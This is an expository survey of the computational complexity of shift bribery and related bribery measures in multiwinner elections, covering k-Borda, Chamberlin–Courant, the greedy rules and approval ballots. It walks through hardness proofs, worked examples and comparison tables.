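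A slightly longer calculation avoids the problem. For each r, the briber goes through the rivals one at a time and records the lowest cost for every combination of the number of votes bought so far and the number of rivals left above r. The briber then picks the lowest cost at which p has exactly r points and at most k − 1 rivals have more. With 1,000 voters, 100 candidates and ten seats, this takes about 11 billion simple steps, which an ordinary computer can do in less than a minute. Shift bribery under SNTV and Bloc is therefore solvable in polynomial time, as Bredereck and colleagues concluded. With a single seat the problem never arises, because the briber has to bring down every rival above r.

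### k-Borda with a short climb

k-Borda uses the same points as Borda with one winner, so it might seem about as hard to bribe. With one winner, the bribery is easy to plan when p needs to move up only a few places. If p can win by moving up t places, at most t rivals start more than t points ahead, and they can be identified from the scores.

With k seats, p can win with k − 1 rivals still ahead, but the briber can't tell from the scores alone which rivals to leave there. If 100 rivals are equally far ahead of p and there are 91 seats, p has to catch ten of them, and the briber must find ten whom p can pass in enough votes within the budget. Bredereck and colleagues proved that k-Borda shift bribery is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the number of places p moves, even with unit prices. They found this more surprising than their result for few voters.

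The proof starts from the problem of finding h people who all know one another in a network of N people, as the proof for Copeland did.

1. Each person becomes a candidate, and there are N − h + 1 seats. To get one, p has to catch at least h of the N people.
2. Each pair of acquaintances becomes a voter, who ranks those two people first and second, then h³ filler candidates, then p, then everybody else.
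3. Each of these voters has a counterpart with the reverse ranking, apart from some fillers whom both rank last. Between them, the two voters give every person the same number of points.
4. Two further voters put every person exactly B + h − 1 points ahead of p, where B = h(h − 1)/2 × (h³ + 2) is the budget.

In the votes from steps 3 and 4, at least B fillers separate p from every person ranked above p, so p cannot pass any of those people.

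Spending the whole budget gives p B points, which still leaves it h − 1 points behind everybody it has not passed. To get a seat, p has to pass at least h people at least h − 1 times each, for a total of at least h(h − 1) passes. In each pair's vote, p must first move past h³ fillers, and the budget covers this in at most h(h − 1)/2 votes. In each of these votes p can pass two people, which is exactly enough, provided that the pairs all come from the same h people. Since h people form only h(h − 1)/2 pairs, every two of them must be acquainted.

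Suppose there are five people, h = 3, and the acquainted pairs are 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5. The committee has three seats, the budget is 3 × 29 = 87, and everybody starts 89 points ahead of p. The briber can spend the whole budget moving p to the top in the votes for 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3. Then p gains 87 points and persons 1, 2 and 3 lose two each, which leaves them level with p. Persons 4 and 5 stay ahead and take two seats, so p ties for the third. If the briber changes the vote for 3–4 instead of the one for 2–3, persons 1 and 3 still lose two points each, but 2 and 4 lose only one each. Persons 2, 4 and 5 then stay ahead of p and fill the committee.

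Without the fillers, p could use a cheaper plan and pass only the second-placed person in twice as many votes. The chosen votes would then no longer have to come from a group who all know one another.

With unit prices, the budget equals the number of places p moves, so the problem is also W[1]-hard for the budget. With only one winner, it is fixed-parameter tractable for the same parameter. If p needs to move only a few places, the briber can still try every way of distributing them among the voters. With n voters and t places there are at most nᵗ ways, which is manageable for three places but not for 87.

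The proof also depends on a large committee, with seats for nearly all the people in the network. The problem is easy if the number of seats, k, and the number of places p climbs, t, are both small. Of the rivals who start more than t points ahead, p can catch at most t and leave at most k − 1 ahead, so a bribe can succeed only if there are at most t + k − 1 of them. With five seats and five places, that means at most nine such rivals and at most 126 ways to choose the four whom p will not catch. For each choice, the method that Faliszewski and colleagues developed for one winner finds the cheapest way to take enough points from the rest. The cheapest bribe is therefore easy to compute when a panel is drawing up a shortlist of five from 200 applicants and p is nearly on the list already. The hard cases are large bodies in which many candidates are bunched together well ahead of p.

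### k-Borda with few voters

Exact solutions are hard to find even when there is a single seat and only a few people vote. Bredereck and colleagues had left open whether this was so in 2014, in an earlier version of their paper on prices. The proof for committees settled the question by showing that shift bribery under single-winner Borda is W[1]-hard for the number of voters, even with unit prices. The same hardness holds for k-Borda, because single-winner Borda is k-Borda with one seat.

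This time the starting problem concerns a network of people divided into h groups, such as departments. The task is to pick one person from each group so that no two people picked know each other. This problem is W[1]-hard when the parameter is h. We can assume that every group has q members and that nobody knows anyone in their own group. Let Δ be the largest number of acquaintances anyone has.

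Each person and each pair of acquaintances becomes a candidate. The proof gives each person a block of Δ + 1 candidates, made up of the person, the pairs they belong to, and enough fillers to reach that length.

Each group has two important voters. The first ranks the blocks of members 1 to q in order, with p directly below them. The second ranks the same candidates in reverse order, again with p directly below. If p moves up in the first vote, it passes member q's block first and reaches member q only at the end of that block. In the second vote, it passes member 1 first, then the rest of member 1's block, then member 2, and so on.

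Two more voters for each group, and two for the whole election, set the scores. They leave every person and every pair B + 1 points ahead of p, and no filler more than B points ahead, where the budget is

B = h × (q + (q − 1)Δ).

In each of these other votes, every person and pair is either already below p or too far above it for p to reach within the budget. Spending all of B brings p to within one point of every person and pair, so each of them has to lose at least one point in the important votes.

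The briber therefore has to move p past all q members of every group. The cheapest way is to choose some member s, stop in the first vote just after passing member s + 1, and stop in the second vote just after passing member s. (If s is the last member, p does not move in the first vote.) Across the two votes, p passes every member once and the rest of every block except member s's, which takes q + (q − 1)Δ places whichever member the briber chooses. The budget covers exactly this amount for every group, so the briber can decide only which member to choose from each.

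The choice of member in each group determines which pairs lose points. When two people from different groups know each other, candidate p passes their pair in each person's group unless that person is the chosen member. The pair keeps all its points only if both people are chosen. The bribe therefore succeeds exactly when no two chosen people know each other.

In a small case, persons 1 and 2 form one group and 3 and 4 the other. The acquaintances are 1 and 3, 1 and 4, and 2 and 3, so Δ is 2 and the budget is 8. Persons 2 and 4 have only one acquaintance each, so their blocks contain one filler, f or g:

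| Voter | Candidates above p, from the top |
|---|---|
| First group, first voter | 1, pair 1–3, pair 1–4, 2, pair 2–3, f |
| First group, second voter | f, pair 2–3, 2, pair 1–4, pair 1–3, 1 |
| Second group, first voter | 3, pair 1–3, pair 2–3, 4, pair 1–4, g |
| Second group, second voter | g, pair 1–4, 4, pair 2–3, pair 1–3, 3 |

All four people and all three pairs are 9 points ahead of p. If the briber chooses 2 and 4, who do not know each other, the budget of 8 moves p up four places in each group's second vote. In one, p passes 1, pair 1–3, pair 1–4 and 2. In the other, it passes 3, pair 1–3, pair 2–3 and 4. Every person and pair has then lost at least one point, and p wins. If the briber chooses 1 and 3, the same budget moves p up three places in each first vote and one place in each second vote, but p never passes pair 1–3, which finishes one point ahead.

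The election has 4h + 2 voters, where h is the number of groups, however large the network is. Ten groups give 42 voters, while the number of candidates grows with the number of people and acquaintances. An exact algorithm that was fast for every election with 42 voters would therefore solve the group problem quickly for ten groups of any size.

### What a briber can do under k-Borda

*Shift Bribery over Social Networks* (2025), a paper on a related problem, sums up these findings by calling shift bribery "typically harder" for committees than for single winners. That is true of k-Borda, but only for exact solutions, and a briber can still find good approximations. Under SNTV and Bloc, shift bribery is as easy with many seats as with one.

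The factor-2 algorithm of Elkind and Faliszewski works for k-Borda by the same argument as before. Suppose the cheapest bribe raises p's score by t points. All but at most k − 1 rivals then finish no higher than p. None of them lost more than t points, so none started more than 2t points ahead. Any purchases that raise p's score by 2t points are therefore enough, and the briber does not have to choose which rivals p will catch, which is the choice that made the exact problem hard.

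With unit prices, the approximation scheme of Faliszewski and colleagues also carries over, with one extra step. Suppose the briber accepts an error of 10 per cent and the cheapest bribe moves p up t places. As before, p catches fewer than ten rivals who started more than 1.1t points ahead, and at most k − 1 others stay ahead. For ten seats, at most 18 rivals can start that far ahead, and there are at most 48,620 ways to choose which of them to catch. The briber tries each choice and proceeds as in the single-winner case. This takes polynomial time for any fixed error, but it is slow when the error is small.

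When there are few voters, the rounding scheme from the 2015 paper also works. With all-or-nothing prices, the briber can find the exact minimum, because a paid voter may as well put p first and the briber only has to decide whom to pay. With ten voters there are 1,024 groups to check, however many candidates are standing. When there are few candidates, an integer program gives the exact answer for unit prices. The two methods for few voters assume that moving p up a ranking never makes p lose the seat, which is true of k-Borda but not of every committee rule.

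## Chamberlin-Courant rules and bribes that backfire

Under k-Borda, p gains one point for each place it moves up in a vote. Under Chamberlin–Courant, each voter gives points only to their highest-ranked committee member, who represents them. Moving p up in a vote therefore raises a committee's score only if p represents that voter afterwards. It can also lower the score of a committee without p, if p moves above the member who represents the voter.

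In the five-voter election, {a, c} wins with 13 points and {a, p} has 12. Voters v1, v2 and v3 all rank a above p, so moving p up one place in one of their votes adds nothing to {a, p}. Voter v4 ranks the candidates c, b, p, a, so p represents v4 in {a, p} and earns one point there. If p passes b in that vote, {a, p} gains a point:

| Committee | Before | p moves up one place in v4 | p moves up two places in v4 |
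|---|---|---|---|
| {a, c} | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| {a, p} | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| {b, c} | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| {a, b} | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| {b, p} | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| {c, p} | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With unit prices, getting p into at least one winning committee therefore costs 1, and getting p into all of them costs 2. Under Bloc and k-Borda the prices are 2 and 3, so moving p up one place in v4's vote is not enough. Candidate p is cheap to elect under Chamberlin-Courant because candidate a already represents three voters well and p suits the other two.

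### When nobody can easily tell who has won

Shift bribery under Chamberlin–Courant is NP-hard because finding the winners is NP-hard. This holds even with a budget of zero, when the briber only has to decide whether the preferred candidate p already has a seat.

Sonar, Dey and Misra (2020) show in *On the complexity of Winner Verification and Candidate Winner* that checking whether a given committee wins is coNP-complete. A committee with a higher score is easily checked proof that the given one loses, but there is probably no easily checked proof that a committee wins. Deciding whether p belongs to some winning committee is complete for the class Θ₂ᵖ, whose problems can be solved in polynomial time with a single batch of questions to a solver for NP problems. Here the questions are, for each possible score, whether any committee reaches it and whether any committee containing p does. Candidate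 p has a seat if the highest score is the same in both cases.

This difficulty gives an actual election little protection, because the officials who count the votes also have to find the winners, and if they can, the briber can probably use the same software to test bribes. The problem is manageable when there are few voters, because an algorithm can try every way of dividing them into groups that share a representative and then easily match the groups with candidates. Ten voters can be divided in 115,975 ways, regardless of the number of candidates. Sonar and colleagues also found a fast algorithm for elections in which the candidates can be arranged along a line, such as from left to right, so that each voter likes candidates less the further they are from that voter's favourite in either direction. However, a bribed voter's new ranking may no longer fit that pattern.

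### Greedy versions

Societies that want representative committees can use the greedy version of Chamberlin–Courant, which approximates the exact rule and is faster to compute. It fills one seat at a time, each time adding the candidate who raises the committee's Chamberlin–Courant score the most. A fixed order of the candidates settles ties, so there is always exactly one winning committee. That committee's score is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the highest possible. In the five-voter election, the greedy Borda rule first picks a, who has the most Borda points, and then c, which gives the same committee as the exact rule.

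The greedy approval rule works the same way with t-Approval points. In each round it picks the candidate approved by the most voters who do not yet have an approved candidate on the committee. With a suitable t (18 for ten seats and 100 candidates), this rule is also the main part of an approximation scheme for the Borda version of Chamberlin–Courant.

Bredereck and colleagues' 2016 paper on committees treated these algorithms as voting rules in their own right. A briber can easily test a bribe under these rules because the winners can be computed in polynomial time. But the rules have a defect that the exact rule does not.

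### Moving up and losing the seat

A committee rule is candidate-monotone if moving an elected candidate p up in a vote never costs p the seat. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2015), in *Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules*, proved that the exact Chamberlin–Courant rule is candidate-monotone. When p moves up a place, no committee containing p loses points and no committee without p gains any, so if a committee with p won before, a committee with p still wins.

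They also gave an election with six voters in which the greedy Borda rule fails this test. A slightly changed version shows how erratic the rule can be. Two seats are open, and ties are settled in the order a, p, b, d. The first five votes are fixed:

- v1, v3 and v5 rank the candidates a, b, p, d
- v2 ranks them b, p, d, a
- v4 ranks them p, b, d, a

The sixth voter starts with the ranking d, a, b, p, and the briber pays that voter to move p up:

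| Places p moves up | v6's ranking | Borda points of a, b and p | First pick | Second pick | Is p elected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | d, a, b, p | 11, 12, 8 | b | a | no |
| 1 | d, a, p, b | 11, 11, 9 | a | p | yes |
| 2 | d, p, a, b | 10, 11, 10 | b | a | no |
| 3 | p, d, a, b | 10, 11, 11 | p | a | yes |

Shifting p forward one place gets p elected, but shifting p two places makes p lose the seat again. The second shift moves p past a, who loses a point, and b is then picked first instead of a. Voters v2 and v4 rank a last, so a committee that starts with a needs somebody like p to represent them. A committee that starts with b already represents both of them well and gains more from adding a.

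The exact rule does not have this problem, since {a, p} is a winning committee in all four rows and the only one in the last two. In the third row, {a, p} scores 16 points, while the greedy rule elects {a, b}, which scores 15.

The example does not depend on the ties in the table. Suppose there are three copies of each voter, with v6 as in the second row, and one more voter who ranks p, a, b, d. The greedy rule then picks a and p without ties. If p passes a in two of the three copies of v6, the rule picks b and a, again without ties.

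Under the exact rule, p keeps its seat when it moves up in a vote, but the other members can change. A proof in *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2017) uses elections in which swapping two neighbouring candidates in one vote replaces the entire committee. The smallest has two seats and three voters, with rankings d > p > a > b, a > d > b > p and b > p > a > d. The only winning committee is {b, d}, with 8 points. If p passes d in the first vote, the only winning committee becomes {a, p}, also with 8 points. Candidate b loses its seat and a gains one, although neither has moved in any vote. Under SNTV, Bloc and k-Borda, a single swap can replace at most one member.

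### Why paying a little more no longer helps

Under a candidate-monotone rule, the briber can safely move p further than necessary. The approximation scheme for few voters depends on this, because it rounds prices and may move p further than the cheapest bribe does. The scheme works for exact Chamberlin–Courant, which is candidate-monotone and whose winners can be found quickly when there are few voters. Under the greedy Borda rule, moving p two places instead of one may fail to win p a seat, as the election above shows.

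With all-or-nothing prices, having every paid voter rank p first doesn't always work, for the same reason. Under the greedy Borda rule, the bribe may succeed only if a paid voter ranks p in some other position.

Bredereck and colleagues conjectured that no algorithm can make up for this loss. They proved it for weighted votes, where one voter can count as many. Unless FPT = W[1], no fixed-parameter tractable algorithm parameterized by the number of voters can guarantee a cost within a constant factor of the minimum under the greedy Borda rule, even with unit prices.

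The proof starts from the problem of choosing one person from each of h groups so that everyone chosen knows everyone else. The greedy rule first seats one person from each group, then one pair of acquaintances for every two groups, and finally either p or a rival. In the votes that decide between members of a group, the briber can move p past everyone except the person they want seated, so each of the others loses a point. The briber can choose the pairs in the same way. p gets the last seat only if every seated pair consists of two seated people. The votes that decide between pairs have a large weight so that they outweigh the votes used to check whether each pair's members are seated.

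The conjecture still seems to be open for unweighted votes. Bredereck and colleagues conceded that using voters with large weights goes somewhat against the spirit of studying small electorates, but noted that their algorithms for few voters also work with weights, so the comparison between the rules is fair.

### A few early changes with many consequences

In the greedy rules, each pick depends on the earlier ones, so a small change in the first rounds can affect all later rounds. Bredereck and colleagues used this to show that shift bribery is W[2]-hard when parameterized by the number of places p moves, even with unit prices. The proof translates the problem of covering all elements of a collection with h sets into an election.

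Suppose there are four elements, 1 to 4, three sets, A = {1, 2}, B = {2, 3} and C = {3, 4}, and h is 2. Under the greedy approval rule, each set and each element has a "plus" and a "minus" candidate, and there is a final pair, p and a rival p′. The committee has eight seats, one for each pair. Most voters approve both members of a pair, so when one is elected, the other loses almost all their unrepresented supporters. The sizes of these groups of voters make the rule fill the seats for the sets first, then those for the elements, and finally the seat for p or p′. In each of the first seven pairs, the two candidates are tied, and the tie-break favours the minus candidate.

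A few further voters link the rounds:

1. For each set, one voter approves its minus candidate and has p just below the approved places. If p moves up one place in this vote, it pushes the minus candidate out, and the rule elects the plus candidate instead.
2. For each element of a set, one voter approves the set's plus candidate and the element's minus candidate. Once the set's plus candidate has a seat, this voter is represented, so the element's minus candidate has one supporter fewer and loses to the plus candidate.
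3. For each element, one voter approves its plus candidate and p′. Once that plus candidate has a seat, p′ has one supporter fewer.

At the start, p′ has five more supporters than p, and the briber has a budget of 2. Buying the voters for A and C gives p two supporters. It also makes the rule elect the plus candidates of all four elements, so p′ loses four supporters, and p finishes one ahead and takes the last seat. These two moves of one place each change seven of the eight members of the committee. If the briber buys the voters for A and B instead, the minus candidate of element 4 still wins its seat, so p and p′ tie, and the tie-break favours p′.

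In general, p gets the last seat exactly when the h purchased voters correspond to sets that cover every element. The number of places p moves is h, regardless of how many sets and elements there are. A similar construction works for the greedy Borda rule. *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2026) finds similar sensitivity in a family of greedy rules for approval ballots, where adding or removing one approval can replace the whole committee.

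A larger budget does not make the problem easier either. Bredereck and colleagues add a seat, filled just before the final round, and two candidates, d and d′, who compete for it. If the briber buys at most h of the voters who stand for sets, d wins the seat and represents many supporters of p′, so they no longer count for p′ in the last round. If the briber buys more than h, d′ wins the seat, p′ keeps those supporters, and p cannot catch up with p′. Even a briber with ten times the necessary money would still have to find a cover with h sets. Therefore, unless FPT = W[2], no algorithm that is fixed-parameter tractable for the number of places p moves can guarantee a cost within any constant factor of the minimum for any of the greedy rules.

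This construction also shows that the greedy approval rule is not candidate-monotone, since p can lose the seat by gaining one more supporter. This probably happens because another candidate loses a supporter at the same time. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) lists the same greedy rule as candidate-monotone when voters may approve as many candidates as they like, so that a new approval for p does not remove anyone else's. Under t-Approval, p can enter a voter's top t places only by pushing another candidate out, which may change who wins an earlier round.

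The same survey suggests that a lack of monotonicity matters less when the candidates are objects, because objects have no claim to fair treatment. But people may campaign for an object, as the product manager does by preparing a demonstration for senior managers. Under a greedy rule, a demonstration that makes the product more popular could cause it to lose its place in the shop.

### Few candidates: one program for every rule

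When there are few candidates, integer programming finds the cheapest bribe for all of these rules, whether or not they are candidate-monotone. Bredereck and colleagues solve one integer program for each possible winning committee that contains p. With m candidates, there are fewer than 2ᵐ such committees.

Number the possible rankings from 1 to m!, and let nᵢ be the number of voters who have ranking i before the bribery. The unknowns are xᵢⱼ, the number of voters whom the briber moves from ranking i to ranking j, and Nⱼ, the number who have ranking j afterwards. The basic conditions are:

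- xᵢ₁ + xᵢ₂ + xᵢ₃ + … = nᵢ for every i, so that every voter ends up with one ranking
- Nⱼ = x₁ⱼ + x₂ⱼ + x₃ⱼ + … for every j
- the sum of cᵢⱼ × xᵢⱼ over all i and j is at most B, where cᵢⱼ is the number of places p must move up to turn ranking i into ranking j, or B + 1 if moving p up cannot do it

The remaining conditions make W win, and they depend on the rule. Under k-Borda, p must have at least as many points as every candidate outside W. For exact Chamberlin–Courant, let f(j, W) be the number of points that a voter with ranking j gives to committee W. Then for every other committee W′ with k members,

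N₁ × f(1, W) + N₂ × f(2, W) + … ≥ N₁ × f(1, W′) + N₂ × f(2, W′) + …

For a greedy rule, the briber also has to guess the order in which the rule picks the members of W. In each round, adding the next member in that order must give the committee at least as high a score as adding any other remaining candidate, and a strictly higher score if the tie-break favours the other candidate.

With ten candidates and five seats, 126 committees contain p, so the exact rule needs 126 programs and a greedy rule needs 126 × 120 = 15,120. In the worst case each program has more than 13 trillion unknowns, but most are unnecessary. A group of 1,000 voters has at most 1,000 different rankings, and p can finish in at most ten places in each, so 10,000 of the xᵢⱼ are enough.

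The method counts the voters at each distance separately, so it does not assume that moving p further is better. But it treats voters with the same ranking as interchangeable, which is correct for unit prices but not when their prices differ. Bredereck and colleagues proved their result for unit prices and conjectured that newer techniques would extend it to all-or-nothing prices, and perhaps to arbitrary ones.

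One of these techniques comes from *Voting and Bribing in Single-Exponential Time* (Knop, Koutecký and Mnich, 2018), which covers single-winner elections. Its integer programs give each voter a separate block of unknowns, so every voter can have a different price list. Only a few conditions, such as those on the candidates' final scores, connect the blocks. The running time grows steeply with block size, which depends on the number of candidates, but only as the cube or fourth power of the number of voters. For Borda and similar rules with m candidates, the exponent in the guaranteed running time is on the order of m⁶ log m. With five candidates, m⁶ is 15,625, so this is again a theoretical guarantee.

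### How the rules compare

The table summarises the results for unit prices. "Scheme" means that there is an approximation scheme that is fixed-parameter tractable with respect to the number of voters.

| Rule | Finding the winners | Few candidates | Few voters | Few places for p to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-Approval, one winner | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Borda, one winner | polynomial | FPT | W[1]-hard, scheme | FPT |
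| SNTV and Bloc | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| k-Borda | polynomial | FPT | W[1]-hard, scheme | W[1]-hard |
| Chamberlin–Courant, Borda | NP-hard | FPT | W[1]-hard, scheme | NP-hard even for 0 places |
| Chamberlin–Courant, t-Approval | NP-hard | FPT | FPT | NP-hard even for 0 places |
| Greedy, t-Approval | polynomial | FPT | FPT | W[2]-hard |
| Greedy, Borda | polynomial | FPT | W[1]-hard, no scheme known | W[2]-hard |

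When there are few voters, the difficulty of the briber's problem depends on how voters award points. Under t-Approval, the briber only has to decide whom to pay, and can try every group of voters, whatever the prices. This works even under the greedy rule, because it does not depend on a larger group being better. Under Borda, the briber also has to decide how far to move p in each vote. Chamberlin–Courant and its greedy version then inherit the hardness of single-winner Borda, as k-Borda does.

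When p has only a few places to move, the way the rule combines the points matters more. k-Borda is already harder than single-winner Borda because the briber must choose which rivals to catch, and under a greedy rule the briber must foresee how each early pick affects the later ones. If the number of places is very small, the briber can still try every bribe under k-Borda or a greedy rule, because the winners are quick to compute. Under exact Chamberlin–Courant, the briber may have to solve an NP-hard problem to test each bribe.

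## 2017 to 2026: approval ballots, and bribery cost as a measure of how close a result was

Many elections use approval ballots, on which voters list the candidates they approve instead of ranking them. Under approval voting with k seats, the k candidates with the most approvals win. These ballots have no ranking in which to move p up, so the briber has to pay for a different kind of change than the shifts used in ranked committee elections.

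*Bribery as a Measure of Candidate Success* (Faliszewski, Skowron and Talmon, 2017) lets the briber pay a voter to add an approval, delete one, or move one from an approved candidate to one the voter had not approved. Every change costs 1 in the simplest version, while in the priced version the price depends on the voter and the candidates involved. As before, the bribe succeeds if p belongs to at least one winning committee.

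In their example, nine voters fill two seats:

- v1 approves a, b and c
- v2 approves b and c
- v3, v8 and v9 approve only a
- v4 and v5 approve a and b
- v6 approves a and c
- v7 approves b, c and p

Candidate a has seven approvals, b has five, c has four and p has one, so a and b win. If the briber may only add approvals, p needs four more to tie with b. If the briber may only delete approvals, b has to lose four and c three, for a total of seven deletions. If the briber may move approvals between candidates, it takes three moves, for example from b to p in the ballots of v1 and v2 and from c to p in the ballot of v6. Candidate p then has four approvals, and b and c have three each.

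Faliszewski and colleagues proposed using these numbers to tell losing candidates how close they came to winning. Many committee rules score only whole committees, so a candidate has no personal score that would show this. Candidate c was one change away from winning, whichever kind of change we count, and p was much further off. The number of additions needed depends only on how far p was behind the last winner, while the number of deletions also depends on how many other losers did better than p.

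When bribery cost is used to measure how close a result was, nobody is actually bribed. Kusek, Bredereck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Bribery Can Get Harder in Structured Multiwinner Approval Election* that the model's assumption of complete information then becomes realistic, because everyone may know the votes after the count. Computational hardness offers no protection here and only makes it harder to calculate how close the result was.

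### How hard the measure is to compute

Faliszewski, Skowron and Talmon studied six rules. Besides approval voting, these were:

- satisfaction approval voting, in which each voter has one point and divides it equally among the approved candidates
- the approval version of Chamberlin–Courant, in which a committee scores one point for each voter who approves at least one member
- proportional approval voting (PAV), in which a voter gives a committee 1 point for the first approved member, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on
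- the greedy versions of Chamberlin–Courant and PAV, which fill the seats one at a time

Finding the winners is already NP-hard under exact Chamberlin–Courant and exact PAV, so measuring the losers' distance is hard too. The results for the other four rules are:

| Rule | Add approvals, only for p | Add approvals for anyone | Delete approvals | Move approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial if every change costs 1, otherwise NP-hard |
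| Satisfaction approval voting | NP-hard, factor 2 | NP-hard, factor 2 if every change costs 1 | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Greedy Chamberlin–Courant | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Greedy PAV | polynomial if every change costs 1, otherwise an approximation scheme | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

For the NP-hard entries in the last two rows, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a cost within any constant factor of the minimum unless P equals NP.

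Under approval voting, it is easy to find the cheapest way to make p win by deleting approvals, even when every deletion has its own price. Deletions cannot raise p's score, so the briber has to bring enough rivals down to it. For each rival with more approvals than p, the briber adds up the prices of the cheapest deletions that would bring that rival level with p. At most k − 1 rivals may stay ahead, so the briber spares the k − 1 most expensive and pays to bring down the rest. In the nine-voter election, bringing down a would cost 6, b 4 and c 3. One rival may stay ahead, so the briber spares a and pays 7. The method works because each deletion affects only one candidate, so the briber can work out the cost of each rival separately.

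Moving approvals is different because a voter who moves an approval from one rival to p cannot move a second one to p. Faliszewski and colleagues used this to prove that the problem is NP-hard when each move has its own price. They started from the problem of finding h people in a network who don't know one another, which is NP-hard even if everybody knows exactly three others.

1. Each person becomes a candidate, and there are N − h + 1 seats. To get one, p has to catch at least h people.
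2. Each pair of acquaintances becomes a voter who approves those two people and charges 1 for each move.
3. A further 3h voters approve everybody except p. They charge 3h + 1 for any move, and the budget is 3h.

Every person starts with 3h + 3 approvals, and p has none. The budget can raise p to at most 3h approvals, so at least h people must lose three each. This uses the whole budget and works only if every payment moves an approval to p. So the h people must lose all the approvals they received from the voters in step 2. If two of them know each other, the voter for that pair would have to withdraw both approvals but can give p only one. The bribe therefore succeeds exactly when no two of the h people know each other.

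Suppose there are three hosts and three guests, each host knows every guest, and nobody knows anyone else. With h = 3 there are four seats, each of the six starts with 12 approvals, and the budget is 9. The briber moves one approval from a host to p in each of the nine pairs' ballots. The hosts and p finish with 9 approvals each and the guests with 12, so p ties for the fourth seat. Suppose instead that the six people form two trios, with everyone in a trio knowing the other two, and that each person also knows one member of the other trio. Any three people then include two from the same trio, so no bribe costing 9 elects p.

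### Why it helps if only p can gain approvals

Bribery under a greedy rule is hard mostly because early picks affect later ones. This problem goes away if the briber may only add approvals for p, because the rule then makes the same picks as before until it picks p, and the briber can plan for each round separately. Under greedy Chamberlin–Courant, the briber runs the rule up to a chosen round and finds the voters who do not yet have an approved candidate on the committee. The briber then works out the cost of paying the cheapest of them to approve p until p has more such supporters than any other candidate. Repeating this for every round gives the cheapest plan. If the purchases get p elected earlier than planned, the bribe still works.

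Under satisfaction approval voting, requiring new approvals to go to p rules out another indirect method. A voter who approves x and y gives each of them half a point. If the briber persuades this voter to approve z as well, x and y drop to a third of a point each. One payment therefore weakens every candidate the voter already approved, and the briber must choose voters so that a few purchases weaken many rivals. With separate prices, no fast algorithm can guarantee a cost within any constant factor of the minimum. If the new approval has to go to p, no rival loses more than p gains, so the factor-2 method that Elkind and Faliszewski developed for ranked ballots works here too.

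The restriction does not always make the problem easier. Moving approvals stays NP-hard under approval voting even if p is the only candidate who may gain, because the proof about strangers uses only moves to p.

When there are few voters and every change costs 1, the measure can be computed in reasonable time under all six rules. A candidate whom everybody approves belongs to some winning committee under each rule, so with n voters p never needs more than n added approvals to join one. Candidates with the same supporters are interchangeable, and there are at most 2ⁿ possible sets of supporters, so the search does not grow much with the number of candidates.

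### When simple ballots make the problem harder

In some elections, the candidates have a natural order and each voter approves a consecutive group of them, such as the parties from the centre-left to the centre. Kusek and colleagues found that bribery problems can become harder to solve with such ballots, although voting problems usually become easier.

One example is a hotel that hires extra staff for the k busiest days of the month. The days are the candidates, and each booking is a ballot that approves consecutive days. Some guests will leave early, stay longer or shift their visit, and less likely changes have higher prices. The manager wants to know which other days could easily become one of the k busiest, which is the bribery problem under approval voting. Each changed booking must still cover consecutive days, so a guest who stays from Tuesday to Thursday cannot cancel only Wednesday.

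This condition explains how a special case can be harder than the general one. If the condition only limited the ballots that can occur, any method for the general problem would still work. Here it also limits what the briber can buy. The results for approval voting with separate prices are:

| Paid change | Any ballots | Each voter approves consecutive candidates | Each candidate has consecutive supporters |
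|---|---|---|---|
| Add approvals | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Delete approvals | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Move approvals, only to p | NP-complete | polynomial | polynomial |
| Move approvals to anyone | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The last column covers elections in which the voters stand in an order and each candidate's supporters are neighbours in it.

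The hardness proof for deletions again uses exact cover by 3-sets, with 3h elements and 3h sets, and each element in three sets. The candidates are ordered with the sets first, then 2h dummies, then the elements, and p lies outside the stretches that the bribable voters approve. Each set has three such voters, one for each of its elements, who approve every candidate from the set to that element, including all the dummies. Deleting the approval at either end costs 1, and deleting those in between is free. Voters whom the briber cannot buy give p, every set and every dummy two approvals each. There are h + 1 seats, so at most h candidates may stay ahead of p, and the budget is 9h.

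If any of the 9h voters keeps both ends of their stretch, they must also keep everything in between, and all 2h dummies finish ahead of p. So each voter must give up an end, and the budget pays for exactly one end per voter. An element has three approvals from the ends of stretches and needs to lose one. A set has three such approvals plus two fixed ones, so it has to lose all three. The briber can afford this only by leaving h sets ahead of p and bringing down the other sets and all the elements. The voters for those h sets must then delete the approvals of all 3h elements, which is possible only if the sets form an exact cover.

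If ballots did not have to be unbroken, the briber could delete the middle approvals at no cost and choose the ends freely, so the budget of 9h would always be enough.

Structure has the opposite effect when approvals may only move to p. A voter who approves an unbroken stretch of candidates can move an approval to p only if the stretch is right next to p, and the approval must come from the far end. The briber can therefore buy at most one change from each voter, so the conflicts that the proof about strangers relied on cannot occur.

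The proof for deletions depends on some changes being free and others being impossible to buy at any price. The complexity is open when every deletion costs 1. Moving approvals to any candidate, however, is solvable in polynomial time for arbitrary ballots and NP-complete when voters approve consecutive candidates, even if every change costs 1.

*Campaign Management under Approval-Driven Voting Rules* (Schlotter, Faliszewski and Elkind, 2018) studies single-winner elections in which voters rank the candidates and approve some number from the top. The campaign pays voters to lengthen or shorten their approved lists, which may be cheaper than changing their rankings. Computing whom to pay is generally hard, even when only a few voters take money, and some cases remain hard when all the rankings fit a left-to-right order.

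### How safe a seat is

The same calculation can measure a winner's safety. In destructive bribery, the briber wants a certain candidate to belong to no winning committee, and the lowest cost shows how many changes the seat would survive. For the nine-voter election, the two measures give:

| Result | Approvals to add | Approvals to delete | Approvals to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| c gets a seat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
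| p gets a seat | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| b loses the seat | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| a loses the seat | 7 | 4 | 3 |

Candidate b's seat is the weak point. If v4 had approved c instead of b, the two would have exchanged places.

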